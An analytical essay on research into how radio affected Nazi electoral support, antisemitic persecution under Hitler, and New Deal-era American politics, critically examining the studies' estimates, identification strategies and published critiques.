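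After January 1933 the relationship changed sign. Between the elections of November 1932 and March 1933, the Nazi vote grew by 1.0 point more where the predicted subscription rate was 8.2 points higher. This result is less certain than the one for 1930. It is significant at the 10% level using the predicted subscription rate and at the 5% level when Adena and colleagues use signal strength instead, while the 1930 result is significant at the 1% level on both measures.

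One of the study's estimates is too large to take literally. It relates the growth in actual subscriptions between 1931 and 1932 to the change in the Nazi vote share, using only the growth that better reception can explain. Each extra subscription per hundred households appears to have reduced that share by 2.1 percentage points. Too few people heard those extra sets to produce such an effect, even if all of them had been Nazi voters and changed their minds. The margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 3.8 points, so the true effect may well have been much smaller.

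### A Germany without radio

To express the results as national figures, Adena and colleagues estimated how the Nazis would have done without radio. They multiplied the effect of one point of predicted subscriptions by the predicted rate in the average district:

- **September 1930:** 0.217 × 18.76 = 4.1 percentage points fewer Nazi votes because of radio
- **March 1933:** 0.128 × 22.83 = 2.9 percentage points more Nazi votes because of radio

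By this calculation, the Nazis would have won about 22.3% of the vote in 1930 without radio, instead of just over 18%, and 41.0% in 1933, instead of 43.9%. The main results give the second coefficient as 0.126, which leads to the same answer after rounding.

The standard errors imply wide 95% intervals, from about 1.5 to 6.7 points for 1930 and from slightly below zero to about 6 points for 1933. The real uncertainty is larger, because a country without radio lies well outside the data. Every district had some subscribers, and a signal one standard deviation stronger added fewer than three subscriptions per hundred households. The calculation assumes that the effect per subscription estimated from those small differences would still hold if all subscriptions disappeared. It also seems to weight every district equally, so big cities, where radio was most common, count no more than thinly populated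 rural districts.

The 1933 coefficient measures the effect of moving from anti-Nazi to pro-Nazi broadcasts, but Adena and colleagues present the result as the votes that the Nazis would have lost if someone had switched radio off in January. Their equation compares Nazi radio with a network that stayed in its old hands and went on opposing Hitler. Silence would fall somewhere between the two, so on the equation's assumptions the Nazis would have lost less than 2.9 points without radio. In their 2013 draft, Adena and colleagues did consider a scenario in which the Nazis failed to gain control of radio but kept their other means of propaganda. They put the loss at 5 points then, so the estimate depends a good deal on the details of the model.

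According to the draft, reception no longer predicted the level of the Nazi vote by March 1933. Nazi support had fallen behind in districts with good radio between 1930 and 1932, and the reversal in 1933 only brought them level with the rest. Adena and colleagues conclude that a month of Nazi propaganda undid the effect of the previous three years of broadcasts. The propaganda may have won people over, or the Weimar government's message may have worn off once the stations stopped repeating it, in which case the Nazis gained mostly by silencing their opponents. The election results are consistent with both explanations. Both make control of the stations decisive, but only the first implies that Nazi broadcasts were persuasive.

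With 4.1 more points in 1930, the Nazis would have come close to the largest party, the Social Democrats, who won 24.5%, assuming that the Social Democratic vote had stayed the same. The 2013 draft suggests that Hitler's party might then have entered government two and a half years earlier. That seems doubtful, because President Paul von Hindenburg refused to appoint Hitler chancellor even after the Nazis won 37.3% in July 1932.

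### Why the persuasion rates are hard to compare

Adena and colleagues estimate a persuasion rate of 36.8% for the republic's broadcasters' message "do not vote for the extremist parties" in September 1930, and 9.8% for Goebbels's message "vote for the Nazis" in March 1933. They warn against comparing the two rates directly.

One reason is that voters could act on the first message just by staying at home. The Nazis also had only five weeks of broadcasting, whereas the government had been broadcasting political news for about a year before the 1930 election.

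The Nazis also aimed their campaign at the wrong audience for radio, mainly poor and uneducated workers, who seldom owned a set. Adena and colleagues found a stronger effect in 1933 where more people were self-employed or worked in a family business or on the land. These groups swung heavily to the Nazis that year. Some of the difference between the two rates may therefore reflect who was listening rather than how well either side used radio.

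Both rates also assume four eligible voters per subscription. If there were fewer listeners per set, a larger share of them must have been persuaded to produce the same change in votes. By simple proportion, three listeners would raise the rates to about 49% and 13%, while six would lower them to about 25% and 7%. Nobody knows the true number, because families shared sets, neighbours came in to listen, and some people listened without paying the fee. This uncertainty does not affect the direction of either result, and it hardly affects the ratio between them unless listening habits changed a great deal between 1930 and 1933.

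### A referendum, a presidential election and party membership

If the stations' political line was moving voters, it should have affected more than the parliamentary elections. The 1929 referendum is a good test because the government campaigned against it on the radio and the Nazis supported it. The proposal needed a majority of eligible voters to take part, so staying home had the same effect as voting no, and the referendum failed for lack of turnout. Support as a share of eligible voters was about 2 percentage points lower where the predicted subscription rate was 8.2 points higher.

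The evidence from the presidential election of spring 1932 is weaker. Only the incumbent, Hindenburg, had airtime, and he used it to warn that electing "a party man" with extreme views would plunge the country into crisis. Where reception was good, Hindenburg received more votes and Hitler fewer, but only one of the four estimates is statistically significant. The 2013 draft had reported significant effects for both candidates in both rounds. The results deserve less confidence because they weakened when the model was revised, although their direction stayed the same.

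The change is clearer in party membership. Adena and colleagues found no significant relationship between radio reception and the number of people who joined the Nazi party in 1932, in 613 districts with usable records. Between February and May 1933, more people joined where reception was good. The lack of an effect in 1932 is not very surprising, since most people who joined then were committed supporters whom a hostile news bulletin would not have put off.

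Adena and colleagues say that radio persuaded 58% of those who joined the Nazi Party in early 1933, but this appears to misdescribe their own result. Multiplying the coefficient for the logarithm of new members (0.0202) by the average predicted subscription rate (22.83) gives 0.46, which corresponds to about 59% more new members than there would have been without radio. That is about 37% of the people who actually joined. The 2013 draft estimated that without radio the party would have had only 5,000 fewer members, a very small difference in a year when it stopped admissions because so many people applied. The data are a sample of membership cards, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

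It is also unclear what radio persuaded listeners of. Joining a governing party can help a career, and by spring 1933 it was safer to be inside the party than outside it. Radio may have converted some listeners to Nazism and only convinced others that the Nazis would stay in power.

Attacks on Jews followed a similar pattern. Adena and colleagues used histories of Jewish communities to record whether each of 1,332 towns had an anti-Semitic incident in each year from 1929 to 1934. Before 1933, incidents were slightly less common in towns with better reception, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In 1933 and 1934, they were significantly more common in towns with better reception.

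### What the change of sign identifies

Good radio reception went with a weaker Nazi vote in 1930 but a stronger one in March 1933, under Hitler, and a cause that stayed constant cannot explain that reversal. If reception had only been a sign of something else about a district, such as prosperity, that made its people dislike the Nazis, it would have gone with a weaker Nazi vote in both years. The same applies to any effect radio had simply by being there. For instance, a family listening to a concert at home was not at a Nazi rally, and the Nazis relied heavily on rallies. If that had been why radio hurt them in 1930, it should have gone on hurting them under Hitler.

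New transmitters did change where reception was good between 1930 and 1933. If the stations built after 1930 happened to serve areas that were already turning towards the Nazis, the sign of radio's estimated effect could have changed for that reason rather than because of the programmes. Adena and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis with each district's signal fixed at its level in May 1928, July 1932 or March 1933. In all three cases, the effect was still negative for the 1930 election and positive for the 1933 election. The 1928 signal is particularly useful because it predates both the political broadcasts and the high-power transmitters.

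The 1928 election is the closest the German record comes to a test of the medium without political content. About 2 million households subscribed, and reception had no detectable effect on how people voted. This is some evidence against McLuhan's view that radio had political effects independent of its programmes. It is not conclusive, because the audience was still small and a slow change in habits of thought would not show up in one election.

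The medium also mattered. The effects in 1930 and 1933 were larger where more people could listen, and improvements in reception between 1930 and 1932 helped the government.

### State radio before and after January 1933

German radio was under state supervision throughout this period, so the reversal was not a dictatorship's capture of a free medium. Karl Jarres, the interior minister in 1924, had argued for regulation because he feared what uncontrolled political broadcasting could do to the masses. Later governments first kept politics off the air and then broadcast their own political content. By February 1933, control of the state had changed hands, but radio remained under state control.

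Goebbels described the takeover in much the same way. In the published version of his diary, he wrote shortly after Hitler's appointment that the campaign would be easy because "we can call on all the resources of the State", including radio and the press. He edited the diary for publication, so it may not record exactly what he thought at the time. But he was right about radio, because the Nazis did not have to found a station, buy one or win over its owners.

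As chancellor in 1932, Franz von Papen centralised the radio network, which made it easier for Hitler's government to control. The 2013 draft by Adena and colleagues dates the completion of his reform to November 1932. When Hitler took office, Wilhelm Frick, a Nazi, became interior minister. The new government inherited a chain of command from the ministry to every station, and a daily slot, the "Government Hour", in which listeners were used to hearing ministers.

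The date of the centralisation also helps to separate the effect of concentrating control from the effect of who held it. Papen's reform was complete, or nearly so, when Germans voted in November 1932. Between that election and the next, control passed to different people but stayed about equally concentrated. The reversal is therefore evidence about the effect of who decided what went on the air. It provides little evidence about the effects of concentration itself, because Germany held no election in these years in which independent companies produced competing political news.

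A pro-government slant also did not always mean support for democracy. Adena and colleagues describe the broadcasts of 1929 to 1932 as favouring the Weimar government and democracy, which fits Severing's attack on the referendum well but fits Papen badly, since he governed by presidential decree without a majority in parliament. In the summer of 1932 he gave the Nazis airtime to win their cooperation. In the autumn he attacked Hitler on the radio, speaking nine times during the campaign. In January 1933 he took part in the negotiations that made Hitler chancellor, and during the March campaign he spoke mildly in the new government's favour. His broadcasts thus count as −1 in the study's coding in November and +1 in March. The −1 means only that the stations opposed the Nazis.

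Adena and colleagues conclude that restricting extremist speech can help the media protect a fragile democracy, and the results for 1930 support them. But the restrictions depended on a government that could keep a party off every station in the country, and after January 1933 the Nazis used the same power to exclude everyone else. Because ministers chose the speakers, the restrictions protected the republic only while ministers wanted to protect it. An independent authority, or guaranteed airtime that ministers could not withdraw, might have been harder to turn against the republic, although neither would probably have survived the spring of 1933.

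### Terror and the closing of newspapers

Radio was one of several things that changed in early 1933. The Nazis controlled the police, attacked Social Democratic meetings and shut down left-wing newspapers. After a fire at the parliament building in February, an emergency decree suspended most civil liberties and the government arrested the Communist leaders. All of this probably raised the Nazi share of the vote, but the study does not control for political violence.

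Because the study compares districts within the same region, terror would distort the comparison only if it had helped the Nazis more where reception was good. This is possible, since left-wing parties and their newspapers were strongest in cities and most transmitters stood in or near cities. Adena and colleagues adjust for many such differences between places, and their results also hold when they account for the number of newspapers and cinemas in each place and Hitler's 1932 speeches there. These adjustments should remove much of the problem, but a count of newspapers in 1932 does not show which ones the police closed in 1933.

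Terror may also have made the broadcasts more effective. With the opposition's newspapers shut and its meetings broken up, listeners had fewer ways to hear an answer to Hitler. If so, the estimate for 1933 is the effect of Nazi radio while the opposition was silenced, and a change of controller alone might have had a smaller effect.

### Transmitters, neighbouring districts and catching up

According to the 2013 draft by Adena and colleagues, the authorities chose transmitter sites for technical and commercial reasons rather than at random. At first, each of the nine regions had one transmitter in the middle of its main city. More powerful transmitters later had to go on the outskirts, and the planners used a population density study to decide where. They also wanted to drown out interference from foreign stations near the borders. Nothing in that account suggests that they considered how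 people voted.

But planners can favour certain kinds of places without intending to, so Adena and colleagues ran a further check. They used each district's measured characteristics, such as religion, occupations and past votes, to predict its radio reception, then tested whether predicted reception was associated with Nazi gains. An association would have suggested that certain kinds of places had both good reception and unusual swings in the vote. They found none in three of four tests. In the fourth, for 1933, the Nazis gained slightly fewer votes in districts whose characteristics predicted good reception, which would tend to hide an effect of Nazi radio rather than create one. The check is only suggestive because it assumes that unmeasured characteristics resemble the measured ones.

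A more technical objection concerns districts that lie close together. Neighbouring districts tend to vote alike, and they also receive the same transmitter about equally well. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, shows how misleading this can be. Kelly generated pairs of random maps in which nearby places had similar values, and tested whether one map "explained" the other. The maps had nothing to do with each other, so only about 5% of the tests should have been significant at the usual level. When values stayed similar over about a third of the map's width, nearly half of them were. Using the locations of German towns between the wars, and similarity that faded over about 300 kilometres, almost a quarter of the tests produced a *t* statistic above five. (This is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result significant when it exceeds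 two.)

The corresponding figures for the effect of radio, about 3 for 1930 and about 2 for 1933, look weak by this standard. Adena and colleagues allow for similarity between districts in the same electoral region, but Kelly points out that this common correction fails when places on opposite sides of a regional boundary also resemble each other, as they must when they listen to the same transmitter.

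There are two good replies to Kelly's objection. First, Kelly's simulations compare raw maps, while Adena and colleagues compare districts within 35 regions, which removes the broad geographical patterns that cause most of the accidental matches. Second, the elections of the 1920s also had geographical patterns, so if accidental matches were as common as in the simulations, reception should often have "predicted" votes cast before political broadcasting began. In an extended set of 156 such placebo tests, 3.2% were significant at the 5% level and 7.7% at the 10% level, slightly fewer than chance would produce. Many of these tests overlap because reception maps change little from year to year, so they provide much less evidence than 156 independent tests would. On balance, the 1930 result probably holds despite Kelly's objection, but the 1933 result would be fragile if it stood alone.

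The reversal might also reflect the Nazis catching up in well-served districts. If they were weak there in 1932 for any reason, they had more votes left to win and may have gained most there once Hitler was chancellor. The 2013 draft reports that good reception still went with a larger Nazi vote in March 1933 after adjusting for the party's vote in the previous election. This makes simple catching up less likely, but leaves open whether the gain came from Nazi persuasion or from the end of the government's broadcasts.

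### How much did propaganda add?

Some historians doubt that Nazi propaganda mattered much. Clemens Zimmermann, quoted by Adena and colleagues, argued in 2006 that Goebbels's boasts about his own work had misled later historians into thinking it was effective. The radio estimates support a moderate version of this view. The Nazi vote rose by 10.8 percentage points between November 1932 and March 1933, and Adena and colleagues attribute 2.9 of those points to radio. Even if that figure is right, nearly three-quarters of the gain came from other causes, including the terror, the prestige of office and the party's other propaganda.

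Those causes may have worked together. The 2013 draft found that Nazi radio had a stronger effect in places where Hitler had already spoken at a rally. People who had seen him may have been more willing to listen to him, or the local party may have been better organised and able to turn sympathy into votes. Either way, the estimated effect of radio includes some of the effect of the party's earlier work.

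Before the Nazis controlled radio, its effect on their support was small compared with their gains. Their share of the vote rose from 2.6% in May 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, while radio stations either ignored or opposed them. If the study is right, radio reduced their share by about 4 percentage points in 1930, when it still rose by almost 16. They campaigned through posters, newspapers, rallies and door-to-door visits, and they benefited from an economic collapse that discredited the parties in power.

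The Nazis gained control of the radio network in January 1933 because Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, not because they had won a majority. Their vote had fallen to 33.1% in the November 1932 election.

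## Listeners' prior beliefs: where Nazi radio persuaded and where it backfired

The Nazis controlled every German station from 1933, so who controlled the broadcasts can't explain why radio's effects after that differed between towns. Adena and colleagues found that these differences were large. Good reception generally went with more persecution of Jews, but it went with less in towns where antisemitism had historically been weak. They attribute this to what listeners already thought of Jews, which they infer partly from whether a town had pogroms in 1349.

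### A listener who judges the claim and the speaker together

An accusation can change what listeners think of the accuser as well as the accused. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the Nazis' claims about Jews were false thought worse of the regime for making them. They offer this only as an intuition, but a small invented model shows the conditions under which it would hold.

Suppose a government accuses some group of plotting against the country. Listeners are unsure whether the accusation is true and whether the government is honest. An honest government makes the accusation with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, since even honest governments make mistakes. A dishonest government ignores the truth and makes it with probability 0.5 in either case. Let p be a listener's initial belief that the accusation is true, and h the initial trust that the government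 is honest. By Bayes' rule, trust after the broadcast is

h × a / (h × a + (1 − h) × 0.5), where a = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

Here a is the listener's estimate of the probability that an honest government would have made this accusation. Trust rises if p is above one half and falls if it is below. The table compares two listeners who trust the government equally at first but disagree about the accused group.

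| | Sympathetic listener | Unsympathetic listener |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the accusation before the broadcast | 80% | 2% |
| Belief in the accusation afterwards | 90% | 5% |
| Trust in the government before the broadcast | 50% | 50% |
| Trust in the government afterwards | 60% | 19% |

For the unsympathetic listener, a is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.116, so trust falls to 0.116 / (0.116 + 0.5), or 19%. Belief in the accusation still rises a little, because the government might be honest. But the government loses credibility with this listener, which makes its other broadcasts less persuasive too. Before the accusation, hearing the government make an unrelated claim about which they had no opinion would have raised either listener's belief in that claim from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, it would raise the sympathetic listener's belief to 74% and the unsympathetic listener's to only 58%.

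Whether behaviour also backfires depends on what it requires. Denouncing a neighbour to the police presumably takes some belief in the accusation and some willingness to cooperate with the regime. The unsympathetic listener now believes the accusation only slightly more and is much less willing to cooperate, so a denunciation is probably less likely than before. A committed opponent has less trust to lose. If that trust started at 5%, it would end at about 1%. In this model, a backfire comes mainly from people who disbelieved the accusation but had given the government the benefit of the doubt.

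### Deportations and letters to a Nazi newspaper

Anti-Semitic broadcasting came in bursts. In April 1933 the Nazis used radio to call for a boycott of Jewish businesses, but they broadcast relatively little other anti-Semitic material that year or the next. Such material became prominent in September 1935, when the government announced new anti-Jewish laws, and then mostly receded until November 1938. From the beginning of 1939, the stations constantly repeated a story about a worldwide Jewish conspiracy against Germany.

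Adena and colleagues related radio signal strength in 1937 to anti-Semitic acts in more than 1,300 cities. One outcome is the number of Jews deported from each city up to 1942, after which the regime deported Jews systematically, regardless of local attitudes. They treat it as a measure of local hostility because, as the historian Robert Gellately found, the great majority of Gestapo cases against Jews began with denunciations by non-Jewish Germans. Another outcome is the number of anti-Semitic letters that each city's residents sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938.

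Deportations were 21% higher where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, or two to three more people than the city average of 11.7. There were also 22% more letters, or about 0.4 more than the average of 1.8. Radio had no significant effect on whether a town's synagogue was attacked in the pogrom of November 1938, but party officials organised those attacks, so they are weaker evidence of what listeners thought.

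These effects are hard to convert into persuasion rates. Local subscription figures stop in April 1933, and the number of listeners almost doubled over the next four years, so nobody knows how many extra listeners a stronger signal brought. The Nazi party also installed communal receivers and organised group listening, which must have reached some people who would otherwise have switched off.

The timing of the letters also makes it a little harder to attribute them to anti-Semitic broadcasts, since most of the period from 1935 to 1938 fell between bursts of such broadcasting. If radio prompted the letters, it may have done so through the campaign of autumn 1935, or by making listeners more enthusiastic about the regime in general.

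### Towns with different pasts

To find out whether the audience mattered, Adena and colleagues needed to know how anti-Semitic each town was before the Nazis took over the stations, since any later measure might have reflected the broadcasts. Their oldest measure, taken from Voigtländer and Voth's *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), is whether a German town attacked its Jewish community during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, which many people blamed on the Jews. Voigtländer and Voth report that towns that had these pogroms also had more anti-Semitic violence in the 1920s, more Nazi votes, and more deportations and letters to *Der Stürmer* under Hitler. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, where newcomers and outside contacts could have diluted local traditions.

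The measure applies only to towns where Jews lived in 1349, which leaves about 300 cities. The table gives the approximate change associated with a signal one decibel stronger, calculated from the coefficients that Adena and colleagues report.

| | Deportations | Letters to *Der Stürmer* |
|---|---|---|
| All cities | +1.9% | +1.9% |
| Medieval Jewish settlement, pogrom in 1349 | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Medieval Jewish settlement, no pogrom | −3.4% | −6.3% |

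In the towns without a pogrom, a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. If the Black Death pogroms indicate lasting attitudes, anti-Semitic propaganda backfired where people were least inclined to believe it, reducing persecution there.

Adena and colleagues also say that radio's effects were 2.6 to 3.8 times larger in cities with a pogrom than in the average city, but their coefficients do not support this. They seem to have divided the gap between cities with and without a pogrom by the average effect. The effect in cities with a pogrom is the sum of two coefficients. For deportations this is −0.035 + 0.049 = 0.014, slightly less than the average of 0.019. Radio thus had a fairly ordinary effect in cities with a pogrom, and the unusual effect was in cities without one, where the coefficient for deportations was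 negative (−0.035).

The evidence for that exception comes from few places. Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, count a pogrom in 72.3% of the towns with a medieval Jewish community. If the share is the same among the 296 cities in the deportation analysis, only about 80 had no pogrom, an average of two or three in each of Germany's 35 electoral regions. The fall in deportations is significant only at the 10% level, although the fall in letters is significant at the 1% level.

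A more recent measure of attitudes is the 1924 vote for the National Socialist Freedom Party, an alliance between members of the banned Nazi party and a breakaway group from the conservative nationalists. In places where that vote was one standard deviation above average, radio's effect was 2.1 times as large as in an average place for deportations and 1.8 times as large for letters.

Adena and colleagues also compared places by how unequal landholding was in 1895. They reasoned that people in unequal places were more anxious during the Depression, and that anxious people are easier to persuade. Where inequality was one standard deviation higher, radio's effect on both deportations and letters was twice as large. They did not test the steps in this reasoning separately, so the result is better evidence that radio's effect differed between places than that anxiety was the reason.

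When Adena and colleagues divided the cities into quarters by either of these measures, they typically found no effect of radio in the lowest quarter and the largest effect in the highest. But neither measure reproduces the backfire in deportations or letters. In a town with no votes for the far-right alliance, the estimated effect of radio is slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. Adena and colleagues argue that such a town need not have been free of anti-Semitism. That is reasonable, but the same point applies at least as well to a town that had no pogrom six centuries earlier.

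Where landholding was most equal, the estimated effects of radio are all negative, but those on deportations and letters are small and statistically insignificant. Only the effect on the 1938 synagogue attacks is significant, and it is weak evidence about listeners because party officials organised the attacks.

### Persuasion or permission

A broadcast can increase denunciations without changing anybody's mind. Somebody who already hates his Jewish neighbours may not denounce them until he hears on the radio that the government approves. Adena and colleagues call this coordination, meaning that the broadcast signals which acts will go unpunished.

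Adena and colleagues argue that coordination cannot produce a negative effect. Learning that an act is safe gives nobody a reason to avoid it, so unsympathetic listeners should ignore the signal. If radio reduced denunciations and letters in some towns, at least some listeners must have changed their view of Jews or of the regime. They conclude that at least part of radio's effect came from persuading people or putting them off.

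This is a good argument, but it shows only that some listeners changed their minds in the towns where radio's effect was negative. In the towns where the effect was positive, every additional denunciation could still have come from people who had already wanted to denounce someone and now felt safe doing so. The backfire therefore doesn't show that Nazi radio converted anyone to anti-Semitism.

Deportations could also have fallen without any change in non-Jewish listeners' beliefs. Jews heard the hostile broadcasts too, and some may have decided to leave the country as a result, leaving fewer people to deport. This would explain the pattern only if it happened more in towns without a medieval pogrom, which is possible if Jews there had more help. The study adjusts for the Jewish share of each city's population in 1925, but not for how many Jews remained by the late 1930s.

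The letters to *Der Stürmer* are the better evidence that the broadcasts put listeners off, because emigration would not explain why fewer people wrote them. However, the average city sent fewer than two letters in four years.

### What a pogrom in 1349 measures

This assumes that towns without a pogrom in 1349 had less hostile populations, both then and in the 1930s. Guinnane and Hoffman object that a pogrom also needed rulers who would allow it. When residents of Regensburg gathered to attack the Jewish community in 1349, the mayor, the council and the leading citizens stopped them, keeping a promise they had made in return for tax revenue. In Nuremberg, a new council worried about the city's debts let the attack go ahead with the emperor's permission. By this measure, Regensburg would count as tolerant and Nuremberg as hostile, although the immediate difference was their councils' behavior.

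How much damage this does depends on the kind of error it introduces. Guinnane and Hoffman set the problem out algebraically. Let s be a town's true anti-Semitism and u everything else that decided whether it had a pogrom. If u has nothing to do with s or with events in the 1930s, the estimated effect of anti-Semitism is too small, because it equals the true effect multiplied by

var(s) / (var(s) + var(u))

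If rulers' decisions mattered as much as attitudes, so that the two variances were equal, the estimate would be half the true effect. Such errors would also make the contrast between towns that responded differently to radio look smaller, so the real backfire would be larger than estimated. The estimate becomes misleading if u is related to something that also mattered in the 1930s.

Guinnane and Hoffman think the link between medieval attacks on Jews and later Nazi support was a coincidence, at least in Bavaria. Several rulers shared power there in the fourteenth century, which made it harder to protect Jews, and in the 1920s Bavaria happened to be where the Nazi party was best organised. Of the 16 towns that fit the original analysis of the 1928 Nazi vote worst, 14 were Bavarian. Voigtländer and Voth (2022), in *Response to Guinnane and Hoffman*, answer that it is easy to adjust for a difference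 between Bavaria and the rest of Germany. After that adjustment, the coincidence would bias the results only if it held town by town across six centuries.

Voigtländer and Voth's later *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman* repeated their analysis without Bavaria. The link between medieval pogroms and the 1928 Nazi vote fell by half and was no longer significant. The link with deportations rose from 0.142 to 0.162, and the link with letters hardly changed. Since the radio study uses deportations and letters, Bavaria is probably not a serious problem for it.

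The two sides also disagree about the deportation analysis. Guinnane and Hoffman consider the adjustment for the number of Jews in each town redundant. When they removed it, the link with medieval pogroms was no longer statistically significant. The estimate barely changed (from 0.142 to 0.135), but its standard error nearly doubled. Voigtländer and Voth seem to have the better case, because how many Jews the authorities could deport from a town depended on how many lived there.

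A different test casts more doubt on medieval pogroms as a measure of anti-Semitism. Guinnane and Hoffman found that towns with a medieval pogrom gave about one percentage point more of their vote in 1924 to the German Democratic Party, a liberal party with strong Jewish support. When Voigtländer and Voth returned to their original methods and adjusted for Bavaria in their 2022 response, most of the results for liberal parties were insignificant, but two for this party were marginally significant. Researchers should expect some false positives when they test several parties in several ways. Even so, a good indicator of anti-Semitism should not predict support for the party that the far right smeared as Jewish.

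Critics also dispute the coding of the towns. The medieval evidence comes from reference works that summarise the history of each Jewish community. Guinnane and Hoffman (2022), in *Medieval Anti-Semitism, Weimar Social Capital, and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, argue that most entries are much less certain than the one for Heiligenstadt, which Voigtländer and Voth had presented as typical. Joseph Francis used large language models to recode the sources and concluded that the original results were fragile. Voigtländer and Voth (2026), in *Persistence Perpetuated*, reply that most of the original results remain significant even with all of Francis's changes, which affect about 8% of the codings. They also say that his codings contain many linguistic and historical mistakes.

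These disputes are about whether medieval pogroms predict anti-Semitism in the 1920s and 1930s, not how listeners responded to radio. Eight percent of 296 cities is about 24. If many of those moved into or out of the group of roughly 80 without a pogrom, the backfire result could change considerably, even if the pogroms of 1349 still predicted anti-Semitism in the Nazi period.

Geographical patterns can also mislead. Kelly showed that two sets of random values often appear related when neighbouring places have similar values, and studies that trace modern outcomes to the distant past are especially vulnerable to this problem. Kelly re-examined 27 of these studies, replacing one variable in each with random values that had a similar geographical pattern, and found that only about a quarter of the results were robust. Kelly names the pogrom study as an example of this literature, and Guinnane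 and Hoffman cite Kelly's analysis against that study. But Kelly tested only the leading result of each study and stressed that the aim was not to disprove any one of them.

The pogrom measure may be less vulnerable than most to the problem Kelly identifies, in which accidental matches arise because values change gradually across the map. Towns with a pogrom often lay close to towns without one, which makes an accidental match less likely. Guinnane and Hoffman count this proximity against the measure, because a local culture of anti-Semitism should have spread to neighbouring towns. Voigtländer and Voth use it in their preferred analysis, which compares nearby towns with and without pogroms.

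Radio reception does change gradually, so the backfire estimate still needs its own check. Adena and colleagues tested whether reception in the 1930s, alone or in combination with the medieval pogroms, was associated with crime between 1900 and 1920 or attacks on Jews in the 1920s. Of the 40 tests, one was marginally significant. This result is reassuring about false matches in general, but the tests overlap, and they do not show that the towns without a pogrom were friendlier to Jews.

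### What remains without the medieval evidence

The estimates of radio's average effects on deportations and letters do not use the 1349 measure, so they depend on the reception method. The finding that radio had more effect in some places than in others does not depend on the 1349 measure either, because the effect also varied with the 1924 vote and with land inequality.

The 1924 vote is probably the best of the three measures. It is only thirteen years older than the reception data, and many of the people who cast it were still there to hear the broadcasts. It also separates anti-Semitism from right-wing politics in general better than most election results do. Voigtländer and Voth explain that in 1922 the conservative nationalists expelled their most radical anti-Semites, who then formed the party that allied itself with the Nazis. But places with a high vote may also have had many active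 Nazi members later. Such members could prompt sympathetic listeners to denounce someone or write a letter, so local organisation may partly explain why radio had a stronger effect in these places.

Without the medieval evidence, there is little sign that Nazi radio backfired, and the argument that some listeners must have changed their minds depends on that backfire. The remaining results fit persuasion that worked best on people who already half agreed. They fit coordination equally well, because a signal that persecution is safe matters most where many people want to persecute.

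Two older theories of radio are Cantril and Allport's, that a shared broadcast makes people think alike, and Horkheimer and Adorno's, that a voice gains authority by being heard everywhere. Both would fit poorly with a backfire, in which one broadcast moved towns in opposite directions. They would fit better if radio had a large effect in some towns and none in others, but neither explains why a voice heard everywhere should have authority only in some places. The backfire is plausible and the letters give it some support, but it is much less certain than the finding that radio's effect varied with the audience.

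### A change of message with the same audience

Differences in prior belief can explain why the same broadcaster, on the same network, affected towns differently. They may also explain why Father Coughlin had a larger effect among Catholics in the United States. They cannot explain why the relationship between German radio and the Nazi vote reversed within weeks in early 1933, because a town's pogrom record, landholding and 1924 vote did not change between November 1932 and March 1933.

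In the model, whoever controls the radio chooses the message, but how far it moves listeners depends on what they already believe. Suppose the government denies the accusation instead of making it, and that honest governments deny a false accusation with probability 0.9 and a true one with probability 0.1. The sympathetic listener, who was 80% sure the accusation was true, is now 63% sure, compared with 90% after hearing the government make it.

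Listeners' trust in a speaker can change faster than their beliefs about Jews. Some Germans probably listened to Hitler more respectfully as chancellor than they had when he was a party leader, and this may have made the broadcasts of February 1933 more persuasive. But his appointment as chancellor led to this change in the audience and also gave him control of the stations.

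## The United States: Roosevelt, Coughlin and competing commercial networks

In the 1930s, American radio stations carried both President Roosevelt's speeches and those of his most popular critic on the air, Father Charles Coughlin. Private companies owned the stations, and nobody could decide who spoke on all of them. Three studies measure how Americans responded to radio in these years, one looking at relief money, one at a speech by Roosevelt and one at Coughlin's broadcasts. The Coughlin study finds an effect on votes about as large as the German effects, so dispersed control did not make radio politically harmless.

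### Roosevelt on the networks

Roosevelt used radio partly to bypass the newspapers. Pedemonte (2020), in *Fireside Chats*, recounts that conservatives owned many of them, whereas on the radio Roosevelt could address the public directly. The networks gave him free airtime when he asked for it. Between 1933 and 1944 he gave 30 informal talks, known as fireside chats.

Roosevelt kept his fireside chats infrequent. President Hoover had broadcast so often that it seems to have hurt his popularity, so Roosevelt's press secretary, Stephen Early, made each chat an event. The White House announced it weeks ahead and usually scheduled it between 8 and 10 p.m. Eastern time, after a popular show, when people across the country could listen.

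A German chancellor in 1932 had the same access to radio as Roosevelt, but he could also keep his opponents off the air, which Roosevelt could not do. Americans who disliked the president could hear critics attack him on another station, or on the same station the next day.

### Relief money for counties with radios

Radio can affect politics without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate, because politicians have more reason to help voters who will hear about the help. *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (Strömberg, 2004) tested this idea on a major relief programme of the New Deal, Roosevelt's policies against the Depression. Strömberg's 1999 draft, *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending*, sets out the argument and estimates in detail, though the published figures may differ somewhat.

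In Strömberg's model, a candidate for governor has a fixed budget to divide among the counties of a state. Promising a county more money wins votes only from people who hear the promise, turn out to vote, and are close enough to undecided for the money to matter. The candidate moves money between counties until an extra dollar would win the same number of votes in each. Relief per person in a county is then roughly proportional to

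(s × t × f × a)^α

where s is the share of people who hear the promise, t is the share who vote, f measures how many voters are nearly undecided, a is how much they need the money, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Strömberg's main estimate of α is 0.18. On that figure, doubling the share of people who hear the promise would raise a county's relief by about 13%, since 2 to the power 0.18 is 1.13.

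The programme distributed $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935 and supported more than 20 million people at its peak. The federal government gave grants to the states, and governors decided how much each county received. Strömberg compared about 3,000 counties using the share of households that owned a radio in 1930, which ranged from less than 1% to 78%.

A county received 0.62% more relief per person for each extra percentage point of radio ownership, after adjustment for unemployment, income, wealth, race, education and other differences. A county with radio ownership one standard deviation (18 points) above average therefore received about 11% more. Most of the effect (0.55 of the 0.62) was direct, and the rest came through turnout, because radio owners were more likely to vote.

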